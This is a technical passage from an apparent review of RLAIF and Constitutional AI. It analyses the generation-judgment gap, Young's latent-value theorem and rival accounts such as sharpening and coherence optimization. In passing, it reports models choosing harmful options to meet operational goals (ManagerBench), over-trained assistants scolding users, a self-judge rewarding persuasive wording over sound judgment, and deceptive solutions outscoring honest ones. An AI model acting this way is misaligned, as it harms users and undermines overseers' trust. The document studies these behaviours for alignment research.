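The earlier null result may be due to a difference in what the two studies tested. Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers themselves, whereas Song and colleagues used the models' own mistakes. A model that wrongly associates a treaty with 1962 may reject 1975 when a user proposes it but approve 1962 when it has written that date itself. For the trivia questions, Song and colleagues also relied on their less stable method, the probability of "Correct". Davidson and colleagues instead suggest that the models had seen the trivia often enough for the gap to close, but this seems less likely because even the best model answered fewer than half the questions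 correctly.

Tu and colleagues' factual test uses a model's own mistakes. Only 23.2% of Qwen3-8B's answers were right, but among the answers it accepted when judging them, about 34% were. Showing it the reasoning behind the answers cut this to 25%, because fluent reasoning led it to accept almost everything. Some of the original gain may come from recognising hard questions, so the gain is weak evidence against Song and colleagues' result. That result is more relevant to RLAIF, and it suggests that self-judging will do little to correct a model's false beliefs.

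### What kind of gap would a gap about values be?

Davidson and colleagues distinguish three kinds of gap: factual gaps between recalling and recognising, computational gaps between finding a solution and checking it, and aesthetic gaps, as when a reader can recognise the brilliance of Shakespeare's prose but can't write like that. Judging harm can involve all three. Whether two cleaning products give off a toxic gas when mixed is a factual question, and working out where a piece of advice might lead takes reasoning. But harmlessness as a whole looks most like the aesthetic case, because there is no set of correct answers to check against and nobody can trace a model's sense of it to particular training examples.

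The comparison with Shakespeare is limited because readers cannot write like him even when asked to, whereas a model can usually write a harmless reply. Bai and colleagues' assistant produced one as soon as they asked for a rewrite, so the obstacle was its tendencies rather than its ability. Young's account traces this tendency to the direction that the policy's probabilities favour. A generation-judgment gap on values might therefore appear in models far too small to check a Sudoku, provided that the judge's prompt covers something the model usually neglects in its replies.

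In the experiments with invented facts, models could still recognise facts they no longer produced after training moved on to other things. By loose analogy, an assistant that has learned to comply with every request might still recognise harm. The replaced facts suggest that it might instead approve of both the harmful reply and the harmless one, leaving no gap between generation and judgment unless a direct comparison brings out a preference. Recognition itself can also get worse. When Chacón Menke and Phan suppressed refusals in Qwen2.5, the accuracy of its yes–no judgments of harm fell close to that of guessing.

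### Do models condemn what they do?

The most direct evidence comes from *ManagerBench* (2025), which put models in the position of a manager choosing between two options, one of which served an operational goal but caused harm. Many models chose the harmful option. *ManagerBench* then asked the models to rate, on a seven-point scale, which option in each pair was more harmful. Every model rated the option that served the goal as more harmful, broadly in line with human raters.

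Both tasks required a choice between the same two options, so the difference cannot come from judging being easier than writing. But the question had changed, because models weighed harm against the goal when choosing what to do and considered only harm when rating it. Using a constitution to have a model pick the less harmful answer changes the question in the same way. This is good evidence that a principle can bring out a judgment that a model's choices do not reflect, but it doesn't show whether the judgment or the choice is closer to what people want overall.

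*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) tests a setting closer to ordinary generation, in which models carry out harmless tasks on harmful text. Explicitly asking for a safety check before the task reduced harmful responses in every model, and in GPT-3.5 Turbo the rate fell from 100% to about 28%. The paper concludes that models can tell harmful content from harmless but do not always use this ability. Some of the drop may reflect general caution, since a model asked to look for harm may refuse more often regardless of the text.

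Studies of the "value-action gap" sound like even better evidence, but they show less. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, asked seven models whether they agreed with 56 values, such as loyalty or social power, in settings that combined 12 countries with 11 topics. They then had each model choose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it. The two answers conflicted in 14% to 19% of cases. Shen and colleagues call the gaps alarming, yet the answers matched more than four times out of five. (If both answers had been "agree" three-quarters of the time and otherwise unrelated, they would have matched 62.5% of the time.)

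A mismatch between a model's stated values and its choices is also not necessarily a lapse. In one example, a model rejects social power as a value at work and then chooses to make decisions for a team, delegate tasks and enforce deadlines, which many people would call management. When their values and choices conflicted, Claude Sonnet 4 mostly endorsed a value and then chose against it, while GPT-3.5 Turbo almost always rejected a value and then chose in line with it.

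In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) asked four models to state which of ten broad values their advice should encourage or discourage in each situation. The models then wrote the advice, and another model identified the values it expressed. Agreement between the stated and expressed values ranged from 0.44 to 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with about 0.30 for random labels. When the models reasoned in steps before writing, agreement fell for three of them and rose slightly for Gemini 3 Flash.

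These scores probably exaggerate the inconsistency. The measure counted a mismatch if a model said that advice should encourage security and then wrote a reply that didn't address it, but a short reply can hardly express every value the model supports. The more useful finding is that correcting the finished reply improved agreement more reliably than correcting the reasoning before it. RLAIF also works on finished replies, and Bai and colleagues likewise found that written critiques added little to revisions in their largest models.

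None of these four studies tests whether the model correctly ranks several sampled replies to the same request. They make a generation-judgment gap plausible for harm, but they do not measure it as Song and colleagues did for mathematics.

### Absent and reversed gaps

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposes that models, unlike people, can generate impressive work without understanding it equally well. Its experiments with text and images support this, though results vary by task. The finding undermines the assumption that whoever can write a good answer can also judge one. It does not rule out self-improvement, because a positive gap requires only that a model rank its good answers above its bad ones slightly more often than chance. A model may do this even if it understands its work far less well than a human writer of equal skill.

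*SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (2024) is a more serious challenge because it uses nearly the same measure as Song and colleagues. A model writes several answers to a question and then picks the best from the full list. The researchers compared the quality of its pick with that of a randomly drawn answer, and found that models struggle to do better. But the test was hard because they sampled at low temperature, which keeps a model close to its most probable answers. When answers are very similar, even a good judge can't do much better than a random pick. RLAIF can make the task easier by sampling more varied replies.

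The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the generation-judgment gap is not universal and depends on the difficulty of the problem and the abilities of both models. It also reports that models often fail to correct their own answers without outside feedback, and sometimes make them worse. This is evidence against methods in which the model rewrites its work, including the first stage of Constitutional AI. It is weaker evidence against the preference stage, where the model only chooses between two existing answers, so a wrong choice cannot introduce a mistake that neither contained.

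## How does the latent-value account explain the improvement?

If a model rates its own answer as harmful, its activations must carry information about harm that had little effect when it wrote the answer. In Young's latent-value account, harm has its own direction in the model's representations, while the model's probabilities depend mostly on a different one. A constitution leads the judge to score answers along a direction close to the harm direction, and training then makes the probabilities depend more on that direction. The mathematics is short enough to check by hand, and it requires less than the paper's abstract suggests in one respect but more in others.

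### Three weighted sums

As before, h(x, y) is the vector of activations for prompt x and response y. The inner product ⟨a, b⟩ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Young assumes that three quantities depend on h through an inner product of this kind. The true value of a response is

$$S(x,y)=\langle h(x,y),\,v^*\rangle+\varepsilon$$

where v* is the value direction and ε is the part of true value that the representation misses. (The larger ε is, the lower the encoding quality ρ, which sets the ceiling on what RLAIF can reach.) The log-probability that the untrained policy gives to a response is

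$$\log \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y\mid x)=\langle h(x,y),\,w\rangle+g(x)$$

where w is the generation direction. The term g(x) makes the probabilities add up to one and plays no part when two responses to the same prompt compete. Finally, under constitution c, the judge prefers response 1 to response 2 with probability

$$\sigma\big(\langle h_1-h_2,\,v_c\rangle\big)$$

where v_c is the constitution direction. A different constitution gives a different v_c but leaves h, v* and w alone.

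The main derivation also assumes that the entries of h are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The inner product of two unit-length directions is then the correlation between their scores.

Two answers can then lie far apart along v* and close together along w, so a model can write something it can tell is harmful. Young describes this as a case where "knowing and doing are decoupled".

### What training does to the policy

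Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of preferring one response to another is σ(r₁ − r₂), where r is the reward. The judge's formula already has this shape. The reward that reproduces its preferences is therefore ⟨h, v_c⟩, plus a constant for each prompt that makes no difference. The best policy under the KL-penalised objective multiplies each starting probability by exp(r/β). Taking logarithms gives

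$$\log \pi_{\mathrm{RLAIF}}(y\mid x)=\langle h,\;w+\lambda v_c\rangle+g'(x),\qquad \lambda=\frac{1}{\beta}$$

where g′(x) again makes the probabilities add up to one. Training adds a multiple of the constitution direction to the generation direction, and the multiple grows as the penalty for drifting gets weaker. It takes nothing away from w, so the policy's pull towards likely text is as strong as before.

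The derivation assumes that training reaches its optimum and that h stays fixed. Real fine-tuning also changes the representations, and Young does not analyze the dynamics of training. The derivation also relies on graded labels. If developers recorded every 60–40 verdict as a certainty, the fitted reward would exaggerate small differences, which may partly explain why Bai and colleagues got better results from the judge's probabilities than from its choices alone.

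Young's main theorem gives the resulting change in average true value:

$$\Delta\mathrm{Align}=\lambda\,\langle \Sigma_w v_c,\;v^*\rangle+O(\lambda^2)$$

Σ_w is the covariance matrix of h over the untrained policy's responses, which shows how much each entry of h varies and which entries vary together. The whole inner product equals the covariance between the judge's score and true value. O(λ²) stands for corrections that become negligible when λ is small.

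For small λ, training multiplies the probability of each response by roughly 1 + λ(score − average score), so responses that the judge scores above average gain probability and those it scores below average lose it. Average value therefore rises if higher-scoring responses tend to be better, and falls if they tend to be worse. Because training only moves probability between responses to the same prompt, the change in average value depends on the covariance between score and value within each prompt, averaged over prompts.

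The theorem covers only small changes, but adding up many small steps gives an exact version:

$$\Delta\mathrm{Align}=\int_0^{\lambda}\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_s}\big(S,\langle h,v_c\rangle\big)\,ds$$

where π_s is the policy for training strength s. The policy keeps improving as long as the judge's favourites are still the better ones among the responses it gives by then. A judge can be good at ranking the starting model's answers and bad at ranking the ones that heavy training produces, in which case the early gains stop or reverse.

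### The example in numbers

Young's worked example gives numerical values to directions on the map, where answers become less harmful to the east and more like ordinary text to the north. The value direction is v* = (1, 0), due east. The generation direction is w = (0.1, 0.995), so its correlation with true value is only 0.10. The constitution direction is v_c = (0.95, 0.31), mostly east and slightly north.

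With λ = 1, the trained policy follows w + v_c = (1.05, 1.305). Its cosine with v* rises from 0.10 to 0.63, where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. The policy still points more north than east.

In the earlier example, two answers lie four units apart from west to east, and the untrained policy produces the harmless one only about 1.5 times as often as the harmful one. The judge's scores for them differ by 3.8, so it picks the harmless answer about 98% of the time. Training adds this 3.8 to the policy's original score difference of 0.4, and the policy then produces the harmless answer about 67 times as often as the harmful one. If these were the only two possible answers, the share of harmless replies would rise from 60% to 98.5%.

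For the same pair, the first-order formula is accurate only when λ is small. At λ = 0.1 it predicts a gain in average value of 0.365, and the true gain is 0.348. At λ = 1 it predicts 3.65, but the true gain is only 1.55 because the harmless answer's share cannot exceed 100%. A penalty of β = 0.1, a common choice, gives λ = 10. So the theorem is useful for predicting the sign of the change but gives little information about its size at the settings developers use.

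### Does the constitution direction have to beat the generation direction?

Young writes in the abstract that RLAIF improves alignment when the constitution direction correlates with true values better than the generation direction does. The theorem does not require this. The gain is positive whenever the judge's score and true value have a positive covariance, and the generation direction, w, affects the gain only by influencing which responses the policy produces.

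The table gives the results for four constitution directions when w = (0.1, 0.995), λ = 1, and the policy's representations follow a normal distribution with variance one in every direction. The first-order formula is exact for this distribution. The correlation gap is the correlation of v_c with v* minus the correlation of w with v*.

| Constitution direction | Correlation gap | Gain in average value | Cosine with v* after training |
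|---|---|---|---|
| (0.95, 0.31) | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| (0.1, 0.995), same as w | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| (0.05, 0.999) | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.075 |
| (−0.05, 0.999) | −0.15 | −0.05 | 0.025 |

With v_c = (0.05, 0.999), the constitution tracks true value less well than the model's own probabilities do. Training on its verdicts slightly lowers the cosine between the policy's vector and v*, from 0.10 to 0.075. Average value still rises by 0.05, because the policy's vector becomes longer, which makes its choices more decisive. In the two-answer example, the share of harmless replies would rise from 60% to 65%.

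The condition in the abstract can also be met when training makes answers worse. An assistant trained to comply with everything might have a w whose correlation with harmlessness is −0.5. A constitution direction with a correlation of −0.1 would meet the condition because its correlation is higher, but by the theorem, training on that constitution would still make the average answer worse.

Comparing v_c with w makes sense when sharpness, meaning how strongly a policy concentrates on its most likely answers, is held fixed. With v_c = (0.05, 0.999), training doubles the length of the policy's vector from 1 to 2. Halving the sampling temperature gives the same sharpness without a judge. It doubles w to (0.2, 1.99) and raises average value by 0.10, twice as much as the constitution did. Developers can therefore use the stronger condition to check whether a constitution is better than simply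 making the model more confident in what it already prefers. That is a fair test of RLAIF, but RLAIF can fail it and still raise average value, as it does here.

Even at fixed sharpness, beating w is more than a small training step requires. With vectors of length one, the policy turns towards v* whenever

$$\cos(v_c,v^*)>\cos(w,v^*)\cdot\cos(v_c,w)$$

A constitution direction that is only weakly related to true value can satisfy this if it differs enough from w.

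A weak constitution can easily lower value instead of raising it, though. Suppose that, among the model's own answers, the less harmful ones tend to be slightly less like ordinary text, with a covariance of −0.1 between the two coordinates. The direction (0.05, 0.999) then lowers average value by about 0.05, while (0.95, 0.31) still raises it by 0.92. A judge whose scores have a small positive correlation with value in general may have a negative one on the model's own answers.

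### Two different quantities called a gap

Young calls the difference between the two correlations with v* the "generation-judgment gap". When the weighting is exp(û/β), the generation-verification gap of Song and colleagues is exactly ΔAlign. It measures the gain itself and involves no comparison with w.

The difference of correlations and the gap as Song and colleagues define it can have opposite signs. With v_c = (0.05, 0.999), the difference is −0.05 and the gap is +0.05. When v_c equals w, the difference is zero, but there is still a gain of 0.10. Conversely, a model that gives nearly the same answer every time has a Σ_w close to zero, so it gains almost nothing from even a perfect judge, however poorly its w tracks true value. This is why Song and colleagues list variety among a model's answers as a separate requirement.

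Their measurements on mathematics and trivia are therefore relevant to whether the judge's scores rise with quality, as the theorem requires, but not to whether models judge along a better direction than they generate.

### Why should the gap be large?

Young puts the difference between the correlations at about 1 − η, where η is the share of the pretraining corpus relevant to values. If that share is 5%, the difference is about 0.95. This estimate depends on the account's assumptions that v_c matches v* almost perfectly and that the correlation of w with v* is about η.

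The assumption about w is hard to defend arithmetically because a share of text and a correlation between directions are different kinds of quantity. In the worked example, the eastward part of w contributes 1% of its squared length, but the correlation is 0.10. One could call either figure the share that values have in generation, and the account gives no basis for choosing between them.

Rare text can also have a substantial effect on the probabilities. If gratuitous insults appear in one reply out of a thousand, a well-trained model will give them low probability, so their rarity pushes w away from insults and towards v*. How closely w tracks value depends on which kind of answer is common after a given prompt, which the total amount of moral content in the corpus doesn't determine.

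The starting policy in RLAIF is also usually an assistant that developers have already fine-tuned. Bai and colleagues began with a model trained only to be helpful, and that training was at least partly why it tended to go along with harmful requests. For such a model, the composition of the pretraining corpus alone cannot determine w.

The assumption about v_c looks optimistic for small judges. If the judge's scores and true values follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, the judge picks the better of two random answers with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. The worked example's correlation of 0.95 means the judge is right on 90% of pairs. PaLM 2 XS agreed with human raters on 62.7%, which implies a correlation of about 0.39. The raters' own mistakes and the judge's position bias both lower this figure, so the underlying correlation may be higher. The policy trained with that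 judge still improved, which fits the theorem because it requires only a positive covariance. A gap close to 1 is unproven, and this result suggests that improvement doesn't require one.

### One representation for two prompts

The formulas use the same h for the policy and the judge, but the two don't process the same text. The policy's activations come from the user's prompt and its own answer. In Constitutional AI, the judge's prompt also contained a principle, a second answer and an instruction to choose. A transformer's activations depend on everything earlier in the text, so the same harmful answer will generally have different representations in the policy and the judge.

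Some evidence suggests that context can change a model's internal representations a great deal. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction in Gemma 3 27B's representations that separated correct from incorrect answers to yes–no science questions. They then preceded new questions with a short exchange in which the user announced that it was opposite day and the model gave two reversed answers. After this exchange, the incorrect answers lay further along the "factual" direction than the correct ones. A direction for ethics flipped in the same way.

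That result might only mean that the direction tracked which answer the model was supposed to give. So Lampinen and colleagues fitted a new direction that still worked on opposite day. In a long conversation about machine consciousness, questions on that topic still reversed their positions along the new direction, while general science questions mostly kept theirs. Replaying a script written by another model was enough to produce the reversal. A science-fiction story clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect.

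These experiments show that the assumption of a shared h can fail, but not that it fails in RLAIF, because a constitution prompt is neither a role-play nor a game of opposites. They do suggest another way for a model to judge better than it generates. Many conversations that researchers use to provoke harmful answers draw the assistant into going along with something. The policy takes part in the conversation, so it may come to represent the harmful reply as the appropriate one. The judge reads the same conversation as quoted material, more like the story, so its representation of harm may survive. The gap would then come from a change in h between the two prompts, and it could exist even if w pointed straight along v*. No experiment covered here has separated this explanation from the one in terms of v_c and w.

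The sigmoid formula also implies that swapping the order of two answers never changes which one the judge favours. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tested this in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, using 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had rated for quality. A small judge from the Gemma 4 family failed to favour the same argument in both orders for 33.5% of pairs, and only 3.6% were declared ties; in the rest, its choice flipped with the order. For a 31-billion-parameter judge from the same family, the failure rate was 10.7%.

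The small judge changed its verdict when the answers were swapped on 35.1% of the pairs where people's preference was weakest, and still did so on 22.7% of the pairs where it was strongest. Adding a constant bonus for whichever answer comes first would be a small change to the formula, but it would reverse only close calls. Either the judge saw little difference between arguments that people found very unequal, or the bias varies from pair to pair. On the pairs where the judge was consistent, its accuracy rose from 55.0% on near-ties to 93.3% on the clearest cases, much as a sigmoid would suggest. Developers who ask for both orders and average the verdicts, as Lee and colleagues did, lose some information to the flips but should keep most of the signal about which answer is better.

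### Is log-probability linear in the representation?

Something very close to the assumption about w holds for a single next word, because a language model's last layer takes the inner product of a vector for the text so far with a vector for each possible next word. The assumption is harder to justify for a whole response, because the response's log-probability is a sum over many words, and the vector for the text so far changes after each one.

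Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, found that some of this simple structure survives. They built large tables with a row for each opening passage and columns for possible continuations, filled with the model's log-probabilities after a small adjustment. A comparatively small number of dimensions was enough to approximate the tables well, which means that roughly

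$$\log\pi(y\mid x)\approx\langle\varphi(x),\,\psi(y)\rangle$$

for a vector φ that depends only on the prompt and a vector ψ that depends only on the response. The pattern appeared early in pretraining and did not follow from the structure of the last layer. It was strong enough that they could generate a sensible continuation of one prompt by combining the model's outputs on unrelated or nonsensical prompts.

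This finding supports the linear part of the assumption but counts against a single w, because the direction that makes a response likely is φ(x), which changes with the prompt. The finding can be made to fit Young's form if h contains every product of an entry of φ with an entry of ψ, since one fixed w then works for all prompts. But if φ and ψ have 100 entries each, h would have 10,000, and it would no longer be the activation vector in which researchers have looked for harm.

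The improvement theorem does not depend on this assumption. Its proof reweights the base policy by the judge's score and works for any base policy. The linear form of log-probability is needed only to describe the trained policy as a single vector, w + λv_c, and to define the difference of correlations.

### Curved values and a best middle amount

Young extends the theorem to values that are not weighted sums. If true value is some smooth function f(h) plus noise, and the judge's score is some function F_c(h), then for small λ

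$$\Delta\mathrm{Align}\approx\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(f(h),\,F_c(h)\big)$$

with the covariance again taken over the base policy's responses. If the judge's score is still linear and the representations follow a normal distribution, one can read this as a statement about directions. The value direction v* gives way to the average slope of f, the direction in which value tends to rise across the model's typical responses. The straight-line theory is then a good approximation where the slope is much the same everywhere.

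The account breaks down for qualities that are best in moderation. Young gives assertiveness, formality and level of detail as examples, and calls this a genuine limitation. Suppose the ideal level of detail is 2, the model's answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and value is minus the squared distance from the ideal, so the average value is −5. A judge that always favours more detail raises the average value to −2 at λ = 1 and to −1 at λ = 2, where the answers' average level of detail matches the ideal. The average value falls back to −5 at λ = 4 and to −10 at λ = 5. If the model had started with an average level of detail of 3, the same judge would have lowered the average value from the first step.

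The trouble in this example comes more from the linear judge than from AI feedback itself. A judge that scored answers by their closeness to the ideal would match f, so its feedback would help whether the model's answers fell short of the ideal or went past it. A constitution can include an instruction to score this way, for instance by preferring a thorough answer that doesn't ramble. It is unclear whether a model's scores would actually fall once answers passed the ideal. Young treats more harmlessness as always better, but the over-trained assistants in Bai and colleagues' experiments scolded users, which suggests that whatever their judges rewarded could go too far.

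The covariance formula is more secure than the linear one but less specific to the latent-value account, because it holds for any judge, including a person, a stronger model or a program that counts words. The previous measure of the gap, Cov(w, u)/E[w] with w as the weight on each response, reduces to the same formula for small λ. The latent-value account is distinctive in its explanation of why a judge's scores rise with quality, which is that pretraining has already encoded the value and the constitution picks it out. The mathematics assumes this explanation rather than supporting it, and the result would be the same if the judge had learned to recognise harm from examples during fine-tuning.

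### How well do directions predict the effects of training?

Young reports no new experiments and offers the account as a way to organise existing findings and generate predictions. One prediction is that a constitution works better the more closely its direction, v_c, aligns with true value. But Young acknowledges that the account has no model of how a constitution's text produces v_c. Unless researchers measure v_c before training, they can explain any success or failure by how well it aligned with true value.

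Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, come close to such a measurement, although they did not set out to test the latent-value account. They took 66 values from Anthropic's published constitution and trained four base models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on one value at a time. They had enough data to run DPO for 49 of the values, with 4,000 preference pairs per value. They also trained versions to imitate responses that follow the value. Then they measured how much training on each value changed the model's choices on all the others, in scenarios where two values conflict.

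If value i supplies the direction v_i for training, the theorem predicts that value j will change in proportion to ⟨Σ_w v_i, v_j⟩. Liu and colleagues estimated the directions before training, for example from the difference in average activations between responses that support a value and responses that oppose it. They then compared the cosine between each pair of directions with the observed change. The best such measures reached a rank correlation of 0.45 with the results, so the geometry of activations partly predicts the effects of training. A measure based on the similarity of the values' written descriptions reached only 0.05.

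It also leaves much unexplained. No symmetric measure could do better than about 0.89, because training on honesty may change kindness by a different amount than training on kindness changes honesty. The theorem predicts equal effects in both directions if the training strength is the same and value is measured on the same scale. The 0.89 comes from comparing the table of results with a symmetrised copy of itself, and a table of random numbers would score about 0.7, so the agreement between the two directions is only moderate. Cosines also ignore Σ_w, which the theorem includes. Part of the predictive power doesn't require access to the model's activations, since a separate text-embedding model did far better when applied to example responses than when applied to descriptions.

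The preference pairs in these experiments came from existing datasets, which the researchers sorted by value. The results therefore support the claim that training along one direction moves a model along related ones, but they don't test whether a constitution leads a model's own judgments to the right direction.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained a model on its own judgments, and their results show what can happen when the judge's direction differs from the desired one. For each of 156 moral dilemmas from classic novels, the small Gemma model wrote eight arguments from each of five ethical viewpoints. It compared each set of eight in pairs for quality, and the winners earned more reward. The researchers hoped that better arguing would bring better moral judgment. After training, swapping the order of two options reversed the model's verdict in 6.6% of difficult cases, down from 14.3%.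 But its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it sided with the person telling the story about as often as before.

The judge did what it was asked reasonably well, since its verdicts broadly matched people's ratings of arguments. Of the stylistic features that training changed, words of obligation such as "must" and "should" were most strongly associated with its rewards. In terms of the latent-value account, v_c pointed towards persuasive argument, and the covariance with sound moral judgment was apparently too small or negative. The drop does not directly measure that covariance, because the fables are a different task from the dilemmas.

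## What other explanations are there, and where do they disagree?

In Young's account, a judge's scores rise with quality because the model stores values as directions. Other researchers say a model's ability to rank its own answers comes from the probabilities it already gives them, or from how well its answers to many questions fit together. Another proposal takes the preferences as given and explains why a model can learn so much from them.

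### Sharpening

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* defines sharpening as any process that moves a model towards responses with a higher self-reward, a score that depends on the model alone. A prompted verdict counts as a self-reward, so strict self-improvement under a constitution is formally a kind of sharpening. The paper's theorems, however, concern a much simpler score, the log-probability of the whole response:

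$$r_{\mathrm{self}}(y\mid x)=\log \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y\mid x)$$

A model needs training to produce the answer it assigns the highest probability because it writes one word at a time. Suppose a reply opens with "Yes" 60% of the time and "No" 40% of the time, and the most likely continuation has a probability of 30% after "Yes" and 90% after "No". The most likely full reply then starts with "No", at 36% against 18%, but a model that always picks the most likely next word (greedy decoding) starts with "Yes". Scoring a finished response is easy, but finding the most likely one is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known algorithm always finds it in time that grows only polynomially with length.

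The paper studies two ways to train on this score. One is to sample N responses to each prompt, keep the likeliest and fine-tune the model on those. The other is reinforcement learning with the usual KL penalty, for which the best policy is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

Young contrasts sharpening with value learning, saying that sharpening applies where a model can verify correctness, for instance by checking a proof. The definition of sharpening is broader, since it requires no outside standard. The two accounts instead disagree about the model's ordinary probabilities. If likelihood sharpening is the explanation, those probabilities already rank good answers above bad ones, and the difficulty is finding the highest-ranked answers. In the latent-value account, the probabilities barely distinguish good answers from bad ones.

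### A judge that only repeats the model's preferences

In the linear model, likelihood sharpening is exactly the case where the constitution adds nothing. A response's log-probability is its score along the generation direction w, so a judge that scores by log-probability has v_c = w. Training then changes w to w + λw = (1 + λ)w, which lengthens w without changing its direction. With λ = 1/β, the result is the base distribution raised to the power 1 + 1/β, as in the formula above.

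In Young's worked example with λ = 1, sharpening raises the share of harmless replies in the two-answer case from 60% to 69%, while the constitution raises it to 98.5%. If the harmful reply had started out slightly more likely than the harmless one, sharpening would have made it more common. When the representations follow a normal distribution, training along w and training along v_c both move the policy a KL divergence of 0.5 from its starting point, but training along w raises average value only about a tenth as much.

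Sharpening could still reduce harm even if values play no part. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request 90% of the time, in 1,000 equally likely wordings, and otherwise gives one stock refusal. Each compliant reply has a probability of 0.09%, and the refusal has 10%. At λ = 1, training squares these probabilities and rescales them, which raises the refusal's share from 10% to 92.5% without any judgment about harm.

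This probably doesn't explain all of the improvement in Constitutional AI, because the crowdworkers who found the trained assistant less harmful were told to favour replies that explained their objections. As a control, researchers could train the same policy on its own log-probabilities and see how much of the improvement remains.

### Coverage, and the evidence for sharpening

A model can learn to favour a good response only if training finds it. The sharpening paper measures this by the coverage coefficient

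$$C_{\mathrm{cov}}=\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

where y*(x) is the likeliest response to prompt x. If that response always has a probability of 1%, the coefficient is 100, and it takes about 100 samples to see it once. A few difficult prompts can dominate the average. In the worst case, any method that only samples responses and reads off their probabilities needs a number of samples at least proportional to this coefficient, and fine-tuning on the likeliest of N comes close to that limit.

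Reinforcement learning can escape the limit by deliberately exploring responses that the base model rarely gives, provided the policy has enough structure, such as the log-probabilities linear in a known set of features that Young assumes. The number of samples needed then depends on the number of features instead of on coverage. Someone who already knew w could increase its length directly, without sampling. Coverage matters for harmlessness too. Constitutional AI's first stage, which fine-tunes the model on its own revisions, may have helped partly by making harmless replies common enough for the second stage to reinforce.

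The experiments used tasks with checkable answers, mostly mathematics, logic and science questions. The researchers drew 50 responses per question and kept the most likely one. This always beat drawing a single response at random, and for every model it beat greedy decoding on at least one task. In every combination of model and task they examined, correct responses tended to have higher log-probabilities than incorrect ones.

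The researchers then fine-tuned models on the selected responses in four of the more promising cases. Relative to the original model's greedy accuracy, Phi-3.5-Mini gained 19.2% on difficult mathematics, 12.5% on logic puzzles and 1.8% on school mathematics, while Mistral 7B gained 8.9% on difficult mathematics. These figures are favourable because the researchers chose more promising cases and reported the best checkpoint of each run.

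Choosing the most likely answer sometimes gave worse results as the number of attempts grew, because short responses tend to have higher probabilities and leave out useful reasoning. Majority voting and log-probability per word generally worked better. With 50 attempts, the models produced at least one correct answer to most questions, so a better selection score than likelihood could have improved accuracy much more. Likelihood sharpening can explain Constitutional AI only if harmless replies are more likely than harmful ones, and none of these experiments tested that.

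### Coherence optimization

Likelihood sharpening treats every prompt separately. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, instead score a whole set of answers to different questions by how well they predict one another. The coherence of the set is

$$\chi=\sum_{n}\log_2 P\big(a_n\mid s_n,\;\text{the earlier questions and answers}\big)$$

where a_n is the answer to question s_n. If the model's probabilities obey the usual rules, the order of the questions makes no difference, and χ is the log-probability of all the answers together.

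Their example is a pair of questions about which sauce someone uses on burgers and which on fries. Considered separately, the most likely answers are mustard for burgers and ketchup for fries, at 35% each, while mayonnaise has a probability of 30% for each. But people who put mayonnaise on one also put it on the other, so mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair of answers, with a joint probability of 30%, compared with 17.5% for mustard and ketchup.

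Coherence acts as regularisation, meaning a preference for simple solutions that guards against fitting the data by luck. A set of answers with coherence χ takes about −χ bits to write down in a code based on the model's probabilities. Few sets have short codes, so one that has a short code and also matches many known answers probably matches for a reason. With N labelled questions, Qiu and colleagues prove that accuracy on all the questions differs from accuracy on the labelled ones by at most

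$$\sqrt{\frac{-2\chi+\log_2 e+\log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

with probability 1 − δ. For 1,000 labelled questions and δ = 0.05, a 50-bit set of answers has a margin of 23 percentage points. A 500-bit set has a margin of 71 points, which is nearly useless.

Self-judging in RLAIF uses no labelled answers (N = 0), so the bound guarantees nothing. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that maximising coherence alone can still work because the pretrained model already carries the information from its training examples, though they acknowledge that their argument is heuristic. They prove that the best starting distribution for this kind of regularisation is the one closest to the process that generated the data, which in practice suggests using a pretrained model. But "best" here means maximising a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, and a method that does this can still perform worse than others in practice.

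In this theory, accuracy also means agreement with the process that generated the data. That comes close to truth for arithmetic, but for values it would mean agreement with what people wrote, which includes a lot that no constitution would endorse.

The experiments are small. Llama 3.2 1B answered 100 school mathematics problems, then repeatedly revised some of its answers with its current answers to the other problems in the prompt. In the best of four settings, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds, averaged over 100 random draws of problems. On held-out problems, it rose from about 30% to 40%. Some early runs collapsed into poor answers, so the researchers generated half of the new answers with the original prompt, much as a KL penalty keeps a policy close to its starting point. The model's developer reports 44.4% accuracy with a different prompt, so coherence may have recovered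 an ability that better prompting would also bring out.

Another experiment gives evidence against using likelihood to measure honesty, but little evidence that joint judging is better than an AI judge with a constitution. GPT-5 wrote honest and deliberately deceptive solutions to hard mathematics problems, and a model with 0.6 billion parameters scored them. The deceptive solutions scored higher when the measure was the log-probability of the text, but the honest ones scored higher when it was the extra probability that related solutions gave one another, as in joint judging. A judge with a constitution would use neither measure, because it gives a verdict under instructions.

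### Internal coherence maximization

The closest test on human preferences comes from Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. Their method, internal coherence maximization, has a pretrained model label a dataset so that each label is predictable from all the others. It searches for the labels D that maximise

$$U(D)=\alpha\,\mathcal{P}(D)-\mathcal{I}(D)$$

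where 𝒫 adds up the log-probability of each label given the rest, ℐ counts logical contradictions, and α sets the balance. The search starts with a few random labels, usually eight. It then adds or revises one at a time, repairs any contradictions and usually keeps the change only if the score improves.

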